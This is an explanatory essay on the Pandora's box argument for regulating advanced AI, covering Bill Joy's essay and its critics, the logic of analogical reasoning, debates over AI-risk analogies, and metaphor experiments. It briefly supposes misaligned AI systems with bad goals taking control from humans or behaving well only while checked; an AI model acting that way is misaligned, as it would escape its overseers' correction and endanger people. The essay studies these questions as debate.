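# The Pandora's Box Argument for Regulating AI, and Analogies with Other Dangerous Technologies

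## What the box argument says

The Pandora's box argument, or box argument, is a case for regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone has built it. Suppose that a company is building a box, and that opening it might end the world. People would want a public authority to inspect the work before the box is finished, set conditions on it and, if necessary, stop it. Proponents point out that AI developers are working on systems more powerful than any that exist today, and that such a system might also end the world. They conclude that governments should treat AI development as they would treat the box.

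Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Society should control a technology that could end the world before that technology exists.
2. AI much more powerful than today's will exist.
3. Such AI could well end the world.
4. Control would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises hold, governments should control AI now. The premises need different kinds of support because premise 1 is a judgement about how people ought to act, premise 2 is a forecast about engineering, premise 3 is a claim about what the engineering would lead to, and premise 4 depends on how well laws and institutions work.

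In this argument, "ending the world" means causing human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. A risk of either is called an existential risk. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be horrific, but it would not meet this definition if humanity recovered. "Powerful" describes what a system can do, across how many tasks and with how little human help, but not what it will do. Those who accept premise 3 mostly have in mind either people who use AI to cause destruction or misalignment, which is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. "Control" covers anything from compulsory safety tests to an outright ban. The drawbacks of these measures differ greatly, so premise 4 has to be judged separately for each measure.

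In the box argument, the box is the technology itself, but the word "box" has two other uses in writing about AI. "Boxing" an AI system means confining it, for instance by running it on isolated computers and restricting what it can send to the outside world. This is a safety measure and belongs under premise 4. A "black box" is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. Today's leading AI systems are largely black boxes, because an automatic training process, not an engineer, sets their billions of internal numbers. Many writers give this opacity as a reason to accept premise 3, but an opaque system can be harmless and a well-understood one can be lethal.

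### The myth

The oldest surviving versions of the story come from the Greek poet Hesiod, who wrote around 700 BC. Prometheus steals fire from the gods for humans. In revenge, Zeus has the smith-god Hephaestus make a woman, Pandora. Zeus sends her as a bride to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus. She opens a jar, and toil, sickness and countless other evils escape. By the time she puts the lid back on, only hope remains inside.

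Hesiod wrote of a *pithos*, a large storage jar. Scholars usually trace the box to the humanist Erasmus, who retold the story in Latin in the early sixteenth century and replaced the jar with a *pyxis*, a box. They have never agreed on why hope stayed in the jar. Some think the jar keeps hope safe for humanity, some think it keeps hope away from humanity, and others think hope was one more of the evils.

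Adrienne Mayor, a historian of science at Stanford University, emphasizes the two brothers in the story. In an interview with Sean Carroll, the host of the podcast *Mindscape*, she explained that Prometheus means foresight and Epimetheus means hindsight. Prometheus warns his brother to accept no gifts from Zeus, but Epimetheus, dazzled by Pandora, takes the short-term gain and sees his mistake too late. Mayor reads Hesiod's Pandora as a manufactured being with a mission, not an innocent girl who could not restrain her curiosity. In Stanford News' *Stanford researcher examines earliest concepts of artificial intelligence, robots in ancient myths* (2019), she called Pandora "a kind of AI agent". She also noticed that the devices Hephaestus builds are harmless when they stay in heaven, as his self-driving tables and golden servants do, but bring chaos when they come down to earth. She told Carroll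 that the only beneficial exception she could think of was a mechanical lion that guarded an Aegean island. She tentatively concluded that people should think such technologies over before living among them.

On this reading, the myth is premise 1 told as a story. The time to act is before Epimetheus accepts the gift, when he has only his brother's warning to go on. The comparison with a real technology is loose in one important way, because everyone who hears the story knows that Zeus filled the jar to do harm, while a government deciding about a new technology does not know what it will do.

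### Bill Joy's new boxes

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, applied the image to modern technology in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*. "The new Pandora's boxes of genetics, nanotechnology, and robotics are almost open," Joy (2000) wrote, and he added that hardly anybody seemed to have noticed. (Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules.) Joy's use of "robotics" included machines more intelligent than people, so his essay is an early box argument about AI as well as other technologies.

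He began by contrasting the new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. To build a nuclear bomb, a state had needed, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone might enable a small group, or one person, to cause mass destruction. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ, robot or nanomachine could also make many copies of itself. Competing companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the bomb in secret laboratories. Nobody can recall an idea after its release, because people can copy it at no cost and, unlike uranium, it doesn't have to be mined.

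Joy expected that by 2030 engineers would be building computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for an intelligent robot. He wrote that it was then "only a small step to a robot species".

Joy considered three responses. The first was to move humanity off the planet, but he asked who would be responsible for the people left behind. The second was to build defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, but he concluded that they would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. That left what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons, which was followed by treaties against biological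 and chemical weapons in 1972 and 1993. He admitted that the new case would be harder. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies, with some loss of privacy and protection for trade secrets.

Joy thus asserted all four premises, but he supported some better than others. He had decades of measurements to show the growth of computing power, but only the opinions of two people on the size of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation had first alarmed Joy in 1998, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy said very little about how either man had reached his estimate.

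### The reply from Brown and Duguid

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a research specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) wrote that Joy had tunnel vision because he looked at technology in isolation from the society around it. Their example was nuclear power. Enthusiasts in the 1950s had predicted a small reactor in every home. Then protesters, environmentalists, worried scientists, the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, government regulators and international treaties slowed the industry to a crawl. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) added that experts as late as 1974 had expected some 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century, and that the country ended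 up with about 100.

They also complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. Computer simulations had shown that molecular machines were possible in theory, but nobody had laid out a detailed route from the simulation to a working device. They thought the step from one intelligent robot to a robot species, which Joy considered small, was very large. Self-replication is also less autonomous than it sounds, because a replicator depends on its surroundings. A virus that is too efficient, for example, kills its host and so loses its means of spreading. Human hosts can also organise against what is killing them.

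Brown and Duguid also thought that an alarm can help prevent what it predicts, but can do harm as well. At the end of the eighteenth century, Thomas Malthus calculated that population would outrun food. By his arithmetic, there should have been 256 times as many people by 2000. The actual increase was about sixfold, and food production kept up. Brown and Duguid called such forecasts self-unfulfilling prophecies, because a society that has heard the warning can act on it. But Malthus's exaggeration also did harm, by providing a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain. They suggested that an inflated fear of new technology might similarly make civil liberties look like a luxury. This is a serious point against premise 4, because it adds the harm of overreaction to the drawbacks of control.

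The reply is a good answer to Joy's sense that events were out of control, but a weaker answer to the box argument than it looks. Brown and Duguid themselves list regulators and treaties among the forces that slowed nuclear power, so their main example partly illustrates the control that premise 4 recommends. The household reactor is also poor evidence about threats because it was a promise that failed to come true, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs by 1955.

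Their confidence about machines has aged worst. In 2001 they wrote that computer science had come hardly any closer to a machine that could learn, use language, get on with people or show common sense as well as a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. They were in effect denying premise 2, or at least that it would be relevant for a long time.

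### More powerful AI in 2026

Few people could now hold that view about language or learning. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. The ARC-AGI-3 test places AI systems in unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported a best score of 0.50 percent among leading AI systems. In September 2026, the foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent under its standard conditions.

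Trends of this kind can slow down, and a test score is not the same as power in the world. But premise 2 requires only that much more powerful systems arrive at some point, and many critics of the box argument accept that. Kurzweil, an early example, disagreed with Joy's remedy. But when the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that faster chips would mean smarter machines, Kurzweil replied in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001) that machines were already getting smarter.

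### Possible, probable, justified

The remaining disagreement is therefore about premises 3 and 4. People who use the box argument tend to treat three claims as one: that a catastrophe is possible, that it is probable, and that regulation is justified. Joy did this when he asked whether people should not proceed with great caution if human extinction is "a likely, or even possible, outcome" of technological development.

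Something can be possible but very unlikely, as an episode in Joy's own essay shows. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, the Manhattan Project's physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They went ahead after a revised calculation lowered the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million. (Edward Teller, whose calculation had started the worry, later said he had been able to rule the danger out entirely.) The end of the world was improbable, but people can disagree about whether three in a million was low enough, given that everyone on Earth was exposed to the risk and almost no one had agreed to it.

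The wording of the premises has the same gap. Premise 1 is about technologies that "could" end the world. If "could" means only that someone can describe a path to catastrophe, AI qualifies easily, but so do many other lines of research, and it is no longer obvious that society should control every one of them before it exists. If "could" means that there is a substantial chance, premise 1 is very hard to deny, but the argument then depends entirely on premise 3, which needs evidence that the chance is substantial. The conclusion does not follow if the argument uses the weak sense in one premise and the strong sense in the other.

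A high probability of disaster also doesn't settle what to do. A measure may fail to reduce the danger or may do more harm than it prevents, and a modest precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely danger. In the replies to Joy, Kurzweil shared his fear of self-replicating technologies but rejected relinquishment. Brown and Duguid thought the annihilation of humanity was a remote possibility, yet they counted government monitoring of dangerous laboratories among the ways to keep it remote.

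## When an analogy supports a conclusion and when it only persuades

Premise 3, that much more powerful AI could well end the world, is about machines that nobody has built, so people who argue about it compare AI with things they already know. They have used atomic bombs, viruses, chimpanzees, dogs and toasters, and have drawn opposite conclusions. Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the unfamiliar case the target. An analogy can make the target easier to picture, or suggest something to look for, without giving anyone a reason to believe a conclusion about it. Whether it also gives a reason depends on the kind of argument it appears in.

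### Decisions and predictions

Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, distinguished analogies that lead to a decision from analogies that lead to a prediction. One of her examples of the first kind is Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. Thomson imagined a sick violinist who will die unless he stays connected to another person's body. She thought the other person would have no duty to stay connected, and concluded that a pregnant woman has no duty to continue her pregnancy, even if the fetus is a person.

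Thomson's violinist argument can succeed even though nobody has ever been in the violinist's position. It succeeds if Thomson is right about the violinist and if pregnancy resembles his case in every respect relevant to whether someone has a duty to keep another alive with their body. Many of her critics deny the resemblance. In her story, music lovers kidnap the person whose body the violinist needs, whereas most women do not become pregnant by force.

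Govier calls such arguments a priori analogies because people assess them by reflection rather than observation. They could more plainly be called parity arguments, since they rest on the principle that like cases should be treated alike.

Her example of a prediction is the claim that citizens can abolish war because citizens abolished slavery. This is an inductive analogy, so it needs facts about both cases and can't rest on an imagined one. Slavery must really have ended, reform movements must have done much to end it, and war must resemble slavery in the ways that made those movements effective.

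More examples strengthen an analogy only when it is used to make a prediction. Freeman (2013) explains in *Govier's Distinguishing A Priori from Inductive Arguments by Analogy* that each further real case adds evidence to an inductive analogy. Cases that differ from one another add the most, because an unnoticed factor is less likely to have produced the result in all of them. In a parity argument, one clear example may be enough to make people see the principle.

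Govier resists restating that principle as a general rule and dropping the example, partly because the rule is often more doubtful than the verdict it is supposed to explain. She quotes a newspaper reader who compared second-hand smoke to half-chewed food from a stranger's plate. Most people are sure that nobody should have to eat the food, but they will be much less sure that nobody should ever have to take in anything that has been inside another person. That rule would forbid breathing in a crowded lift. Freeman adds that even a good parity argument holds only if other things are equal, because a new case can involve a consideration that the example lacked.

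The Pandora's Box argument is a parity argument. It uses an imagined box to get people to agree that society should control a thing that might end the world, so the box doesn't have to exist. The comparison with nuclear weapons is an inductive analogy when someone uses it to predict how dangerous AI will be or how well treaties will restrain it. Its strength then depends on the facts about bombs and AI.

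Many arguments combine a factual claim with a decision about what to do. *Analogy bank for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this example: AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, so governments should regulate it as they regulate cigarettes. The principle behind the decision is easy to accept. But the claim that AI might do more harm than good is factual, and the decades of medical statistics that established the harm of smoking are no evidence for it.

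### Morphine and meperidine

The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an analogy in 1921, and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed his scheme in the 1960s. The positive analogy is the features that the source and target are known to share, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target. Someone who predicts by analogy takes a feature from the neutral analogy and claims that the target has it too.

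The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of analogical reasoning from pharmacology. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar in structure to morphine, as remedies for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice's tails curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might, like morphine, relieve pain.

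| | Morphine (source) | Meperidine (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Curves the tails of mice | Similar structure; also curves the tails of mice |
| Negative analogy | Comes from the opium poppy | Comes from a laboratory |
| Neutral analogy | Relieves pain | Not known in 1934 |

Hesse required that the source and target of a good scientific analogy have observable similarities, that the shared features be causally connected to the inferred one in the source, and that the target not lack anything essential to that connection. These conditions are roughly right but too strict, because they would rule out the analogy Benjamin Franklin used in 1749 to predict that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He had listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals, but he knew of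 no causal link between any of them and the attraction to points.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two looser tests in 2010. First, the shared features must have a clear connection to the inferred one in the source, though it need not be causal. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, meaning that no known difference would break it.

Schaumann's guess passes both. Morphine relieves pain and makes mice curve their tails, and both effects depend on its molecular structure. A similar molecule that also curved the tails of mice therefore had a fair chance of relieving pain too, and nobody knew of a difference between the drugs that would prevent this. Meperidine was made in a laboratory rather than extracted from poppies, but a molecule's origin doesn't change how the body responds to it. If Schaumann had known that meperidine could not reach the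 nervous system, his argument would have failed, however many other features the two drugs shared.

The philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets is much weaker. Reid correctly noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis and that several have moons, but he had no evidence that moons or rotation had anything to do with life on Earth.

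An analogy can support a conclusion better when the resemblance is less close, because some differences make the conclusion more likely. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. This argument is stronger for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for the cold Mars of today, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder. Similarly, Joy thought self-replicating robots more worrying than nuclear bombs partly because, unlike bombs, they would not require rare materials.

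So there is no point in counting similarities. The philosopher John Stuart Mill suggested that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in another is 0.9. But nobody knows how to count properties. "Melts metals," for example, could be one property or one for each metal. The people who list the properties are also rarely neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an advocate will highlight similarities while a critic will play up differences.

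When an analogy passes Bartha's tests, he claims only that its conclusion deserves investigation, not that it has any particular probability. Schaumann's comparison was a good reason to test meperidine, but it took tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people to show that the drug worked. Likewise, a good analogy between AI and something dangerous would be a reason to investigate premise 3, but it would not establish whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million.

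### Which past cases to count

People usually estimate a probability by counting past cases, and the group of cases they count is called the reference class. The reference class problem is that everything belongs to many classes, which can give different probabilities. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a sixty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons is to die within ten years. The death rates for sixty-year-old men, for smokers and for marathon runners may all be accurate, but they will differ. The insurer could count only sixty-year-old men who smoke and run marathons, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate.

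An insurer can partly solve the problem of choosing a reference class because it has records of millions of deaths, which show how much smoking and exercise matter. There are no comparable records of civilisations that built advanced AI. Technologies such as electricity and the printing press have never caused human extinction, but less capable species have often gone extinct when a more capable one arrived. Brown and Duguid's example of the household nuclear reactor suggests a third class, failed predictions about technology. AI fits all these descriptions, at least if the forecasts about it are right. Choosing between them requires knowing which features make a technology dangerous, and that is much of what counting past cases was supposed to reveal.

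This can happen without dishonesty. People who already think of AI as a tool will find the history of tools relevant, while those who think of it as a rival will look to the history of rivals. It helps to choose the class before knowing the rate, or to calculate the rate for several classes and report how much it varies. For AI, the range would probably be so wide that we would learn more about the uncertainty than about the danger.

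### Barnett's case against AI risk analogies

Matthew Barnett's *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (January 2024) is the most direct attack on the use of analogies in this debate. Barnett quoted ten of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had likened advanced AI to a superior alien species, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to nuclear weapons and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to an engineered virus. Barnett objected that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments, and often mean them as arguments. He did not object to analogies that explain an idea or convey how someone feels about it.

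He also complains that a vivid comparison gives the impression that there is a specific and credible model of how AI will behave, when nobody has put one forward. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, once repeated a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. The comparison gives listeners a detailed picture, including an animal nature that upbringing cannot remove and a moment when it breaks out, but whether AI systems have anything like that nature is disputed.

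Barnett asked why Cotra had chosen a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He conceded that the chimpanzee analogy shows misalignment is logically possible, since a well-behaved creature may still be dangerous, but he saw no reason to think it shows misalignment is likely.

Barnett made a similar point about human evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet modern people use contraception. The researcher Nate Soares takes this as a warning that training an AI system towards a goal may not make it pursue that goal. Barnett suggested that one could equally compare AI training with the way a person learns during a lifetime, and he cited an objection by the AI researcher Quintin Pope. The worry is that an AI system trained in one environment will behave differently in another. But nobody moved a Stone Age person to a modern city. Modern people grow up and learn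 in the modern world, so in Pope's view they are the product of a separate training run. In Bartha's terms, Pope claims that this difference breaks the connection. One reader replied that genes are the most fixed part of a person and do come from ancient conditions, so the evolutionary comparison is better than Pope allows.

Barnett's last complaint is that people who worry about AI apply a double standard to analogies. They readily find fault with comparisons to a toaster or Google Maps. Cotra, for example, said that a programmer wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, whereas nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour that way. Barnett accepted that Google Maps is a bad comparison, but he wanted people to examine the comparison to chimpanzees just as strictly.

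He thought analogies could form part of a serious argument if someone looked for all the relevant cases, not only those with the right emotional associations. This would prevent people from picking single cases to suit themselves, but they would still have to decide which cases are relevant, so the reference class problem would remain.

### In defence of analogies

Several commenters on Barnett's post doubted that anyone can think about an unfamiliar subject without analogies. One commenter, David Manheim, pointed out that the AI systems in question do not exist yet, so nobody can describe their workings directly. Barnett had called his expectations a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim answered that "straightforward" is itself a metaphor, which makes a steady continuation sound simpler than a sudden change. He described Barnett's alternative as reasoning by analogy "with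 extra steps".

Other readers found a larger analogy in the post. Barnett had described AI systems as born into human society, shaped by people, sharing their concepts and filling "human-shaped holes" in the world. One critic thought this sounded reassuring only because it made readers think of children. The same systems would sound alarming, the critic argued, if they were described as opaque minds with unknown goals that were everywhere and befriended millions of people. Barnett replied that he had been deliberately evocative there and had kept the passage separate from his argument. He then added a paragraph to the post saying explicitly that the passage was a picture and not an argument. The exchange still supports his critics to some extent, because it shows how easily a writer who is trying to avoid analogies can use one anyway.

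The same critic argued that an open analogy is safer than a hidden one. Anyone who says that AI is like a chimpanzee states an assumption that others can attack. A technical-sounding paragraph that relies on the same comparison without naming it takes much longer to answer. This seems right if listeners stop to examine the comparison, but Barnett complained that they usually don't.

Another reply was that people should judge a comparison by the point it makes, not by how alike the two things are overall. Shakespeare could compare a person to a summer's day even though the two differ in most ways. Advanced AI will be like aliens in some ways and not in others, and whether the differences matter depends on what the speaker is trying to prove. Bartha's tests likewise apply to a particular inference, not to a pair of objects. Chris Leong, another commenter, defended the chimpanzee analogy on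 these grounds. Many people assume that an AI system will turn out well if developers treat it well, as a child might, and the chimpanzee analogy is a reminder that upbringing is not everything.

In the argument about dogs, one reader objected that the golden retriever is the more selectively chosen example, because humans have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. Barnett replied that researchers do not selectively breed chimpanzees, whereas developers do select AI systems for good behaviour. This favours the comparison with dogs, which passes the first of Bartha's tests because there is a known connection between selection and friendliness in dogs. Whether it passes the other depends on whether selecting AI systems for good behaviour in training also makes them behave well when nobody is checking. The comparison was useful because it led to this question,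 which researchers can study in AI systems but cannot answer by looking at dogs or chimpanzees.

On the whole, the replies show that Barnett's advice to "largely stop relying on analogies" is too sweeping, but they don't refute his main point. Hardly anyone in the discussion claimed that the chimpanzee or alien analogy shows catastrophe is likely. Participants defended these analogies as ways to explain a worry, find out where people disagree or correct a false assumption, and Barnett had already allowed some of those uses.

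### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

Analogies may sway people even if they are weak evidence. The best-known experiments on this are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on the imaginary city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood. The others read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both versions contained the same statistics, including a rise from 330 murders a year to more than 500. The students then wrote down what Addison should do about the crime.

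People who had read about a beast were more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals and toughening the law, while those who had read about a virus were more likely to suggest looking for root causes, reducing poverty and improving education. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had asked 28 other people how to deal with a literal beast or virus in a city, and their answers followed the same pattern. They suggested hunting the beast and caging or killing it, but tracing the virus to its source and preventing its spread.

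Four online experiments followed, each with 185 to 347 participants. In one, a single word, "beast" or "virus", was enough to produce a difference. In another, participants thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, and the difference disappeared, so having the word in mind was not enough. When participants chose which of four issues to investigate further, such as schools or the police force, the metaphor influenced their choice if it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next. When asked what had influenced them, participants pointed to the statistics, which were the same for everyone.

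Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor changed opinions on crime by more than the existing difference between Democrats and Republicans. In later experiments, published in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they found an effect even when participants picked the best solutions from a list and so could see the alternatives.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted this finding. The earlier experiments had compared the beast only with the virus, so it was unclear whether either metaphor had changed what people would have thought without one. The report also contained other metaphors, such as a city whose "defense systems have weakened", which might have reinforced the opening word. Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that called crime simply a "problem" and wrote a plainer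 text without the supporting metaphors. In two of their four experiments, they asked people for their preferences both before and after reading. They ran the first experiment in Dutch, about the real town of Almere, and the others in the United States.

The study found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whether the text described crime as a beast, a virus or a problem.

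Steen and colleagues checked whether their studies were too small to find an effect. They measured effect size with *f*, which compares the differences between groups with the spread of answers within them. By convention, 0.25 is a medium effect and 0.10 a small one. Their first three experiments each had about a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium effect, but less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small one. They calculated that they would need at least 967 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, so they made the fourth experiment large enough to look for one. Their results make a medium or large effect unlikely under their conditions, but cannot completely exclude a small one. They also do not show that the original results were mistaken, because the follow-up used a changed design.

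In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the public's views on crime had shifted since their earlier work. This matters because researchers have to know which policies people currently associate with a beast or a virus. In two new experiments, they again found that the metaphors had an influence. Together, these studies suggest that a metaphor can sometimes affect what people want done, but that the effect depends on details of wording and timing and may often be small.

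Crime is also a familiar subject on which most people already have opinions. A metaphor might influence views about AI more, because many people know little about AI, or less, because they have already heard so many metaphors for it. *From tools to thieves* (2025) reports the metaphors for AI that a nationally representative sample of more than 12,000 Americans came up with between May 2023 and August 2024. But a person who calls AI a thief may already have disliked it, so this kind of survey can't show whether the metaphor affected their opinion. To measure the effect of the Pandora's box metaphor, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same facts about AI, with the metaphor for one group, a friendlier comparison for another and no comparison for a third.

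### Analogies in law and policy

Lawyers and officials cannot wait for such results, because they have to describe AI before they can write rules about it. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), by the AI law researcher Matthijs Maas, reviews the comparisons they use and collects 55 analogies for AI. Some concern what AI is or how it works, some people's relationship to it, and others its uses or side effects.

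Maas argues that metaphors influence policy at five stages, affecting which technologies people develop, how academics study the consequences, which problems reach the regulatory agenda, how policymakers debate them, and how legislatures and courts respond. He also describes disputes over the internet in which the choice of analogy materially affected the rules. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives some of his examples for AI. An official may call AI a "critical strategic asset", a "generally enabling technology", "our creation" or an "agent". Maas thinks none of these is strictly right or wrong. But a government that sees AI as a strategic asset will probably think first of rivals and export controls, while one that sees it as an enabling technology will probably think first of industries and standards.

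Courts have a particular reason to take analogies seriously, because they have to decide like cases alike. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the case of a woman who fell ill after finding a dead snail in her ginger beer. It held that the manufacturer owed her reasonable care, partly because she had no opportunity to examine the drink before it reached her. A later court applied the principle to engineers whose careless repair had caused a lift to fall. But another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

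The courts grouped the lift with the bottle of ginger beer rather than with the crane, which it resembles much more, because the judgement depended on whether the injured person could have checked for the danger. These parity arguments from real cases show how much work it takes to find the feature that matters. A lawyer who wanted to extend the principle to AI would have to argue that users can't inspect an AI system any more than the woman could inspect her drink.

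Pandora's box is unlikely to help a judge in this way. It is more likely to influence governments when they set their agendas, because it gives them a reason to act early but no guidance on which systems to control or how.

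## What the imagined box shows

Whether the Pandora's box argument gives governments a reason to act early depends on which box people imagine. Perhaps everyone knows that opening it will kill them, or nobody knows what is inside. It could be the latest in a series of ever larger boxes, where the earlier ones did no harm. Or it could hold something wonderful, along with some chance of ruin. The usual wording, a box that "might" end the world, fits all four, but premise 1 (that society should control such a technology before it exists) is much more convincing for some than for others.

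### A box that everyone knows is lethal

If engineers had proved that opening the box would kill everyone, a reasonable person would want a public authority to stop the work before the company finished it.

This verdict defeats two common replies to people who want to regulate AI. One is that there is nothing to worry about because advanced AI does not exist yet. But the box does not exist yet either, and there is plenty to worry about. The other reply is that governments never regulate before harm occurs. In fact they already do, since drug companies have to test a new medicine before they sell it. Waiting for harm would also be a bad policy for the box, because the first harm would leave nobody alive to pass a law. Both replies rely on general rules, and one clear exception, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute a general rule.

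The lethal box shows that regulating before any harm is sometimes right, but someone could still hold that it is usually a mistake and that AI is one of the usual cases. The story also makes the regulator's job look simple, because it involves one company and a clear moment, before anyone lifts the lid, when an inspection can still help. AI development has no obvious moment like this. Developers train a system, test it, use it themselves and release it in stages, and a misaligned system might do harm at any of these stages, so the story does not show when control should begin.

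The imagined box is also an unusually easy case, because nobody would gain from opening it. A company that knew what was inside would hardly need a law to keep it from opening the box. Governments mostly need laws against dangers that some people profit from or do not believe in.

The lethal box cannot show that AI is dangerous, because the storyteller simply made the box dangerous. Critics therefore accuse the box argument of begging the question, or assuming what it has to prove. The same argument can be made about lawnmowers. If a company were building a box that would end the world, we would stop it; a company is building a more powerful lawnmower; so we should stop the lawnmower. The claim about the box is still true, and the argument is silly only because we know from experience that lawnmowers do not end the world. Since the story works equally well with AI and with lawnmowers, it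 can't be used to determine which of them is dangerous.

The charge of circularity is fair against some uses of the box and not others. The full argument is not circular, because the claim that AI could well end the world is an explicit premise (premise 3), and supporters can offer evidence for it. The lethal box is a real answer to someone who accepts premise 3 but wants to wait for the first accident. But it is not evidence for premise 3, so it is a mistake to treat a doubter's agreement about the box as a concession about AI.

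Some people think that AI is close to the lethal box. In a comment on *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post by Logan Zoellner on the forum LessWrong, a user called RobertM argued that very capable AI will probably not have values friendly to humans, because nobody knows how to give an AI system any particular set of values. RobertM called this self-evidently true. Zoellner answered that a fact can't be self-evident if many people disagree with it. Another commenter said that nobody had proved AI systems would be driven by values at all. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out other disputed claims, such as that superhuman AI systems with bad goals could take control of the future from humans. Thinking about the box will not settle these disputes, because they are about machines.

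### A box with unknown contents

If nobody knows what is in the box, it is tempting to say that it will either end the world or not, so the chance is one half. Seth Herd, another commenter on Zoellner's post, came close to this. Herd wrote that no species has ever designed something smarter than itself, so there are no relevant past cases, and put the starting probability of doom at "around .5 for sheer lack of evidence either way". (Herd counted a permanent dystopia as doom.)

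Such estimates rely on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour one over another. The result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. "Lethal or not lethal" gives a one in two chance of lethality, while "lethal, harmless or useful" gives one in three. Applied the first way, the rule would also assign a one in two chance of doom to any other invention that nobody understands. One commenter complained that this attitude would lead to worrying about everything, and that people should first have something that strongly distinguishes AI from other ideas. The reply was that many people whom the writer considered smart were worried about AI, which may be evidence but is no longer an argument from ignorance.

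People who don't know what is in the box have more reason to inspect it than to settle on a probability of disaster. If looking inside takes little effort and a mistake would be irreversible, a reasonable person looks, whether they think the chance of disaster is one in two or one in ten thousand. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) mentions a real case. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, smashes atomic nuclei together, and some people feared that this might destroy the Earth. Physicists wrote a detailed report on the danger, although the collider had harmed nobody. They concluded that if such a disaster were possible, natural events such as cosmic ray collisions would almost certainly cause it before the collider did. There is no comparable natural evidence about advanced AI, so an inspector would have to study the systems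 themselves.

Herd also wanted people to look at the details, and compared the AI debate to one about whether people could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour, held before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine. Both sides would have had decent arguments, but in fact people often survive and sometimes die, depending on the engineering and the pilot. A user called tailcalled objected that speedboats are a special case because people build them for leisure, anyone killed in one can't recommend it to friends, and governments go after manufacturers who ignore the danger. Herd conceded that the comparison might not be good. Tailcalled's point also matters for the box, because customers and governments can correct a dangerous technology only if its accidents leave most people alive.

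### A series of ever larger boxes

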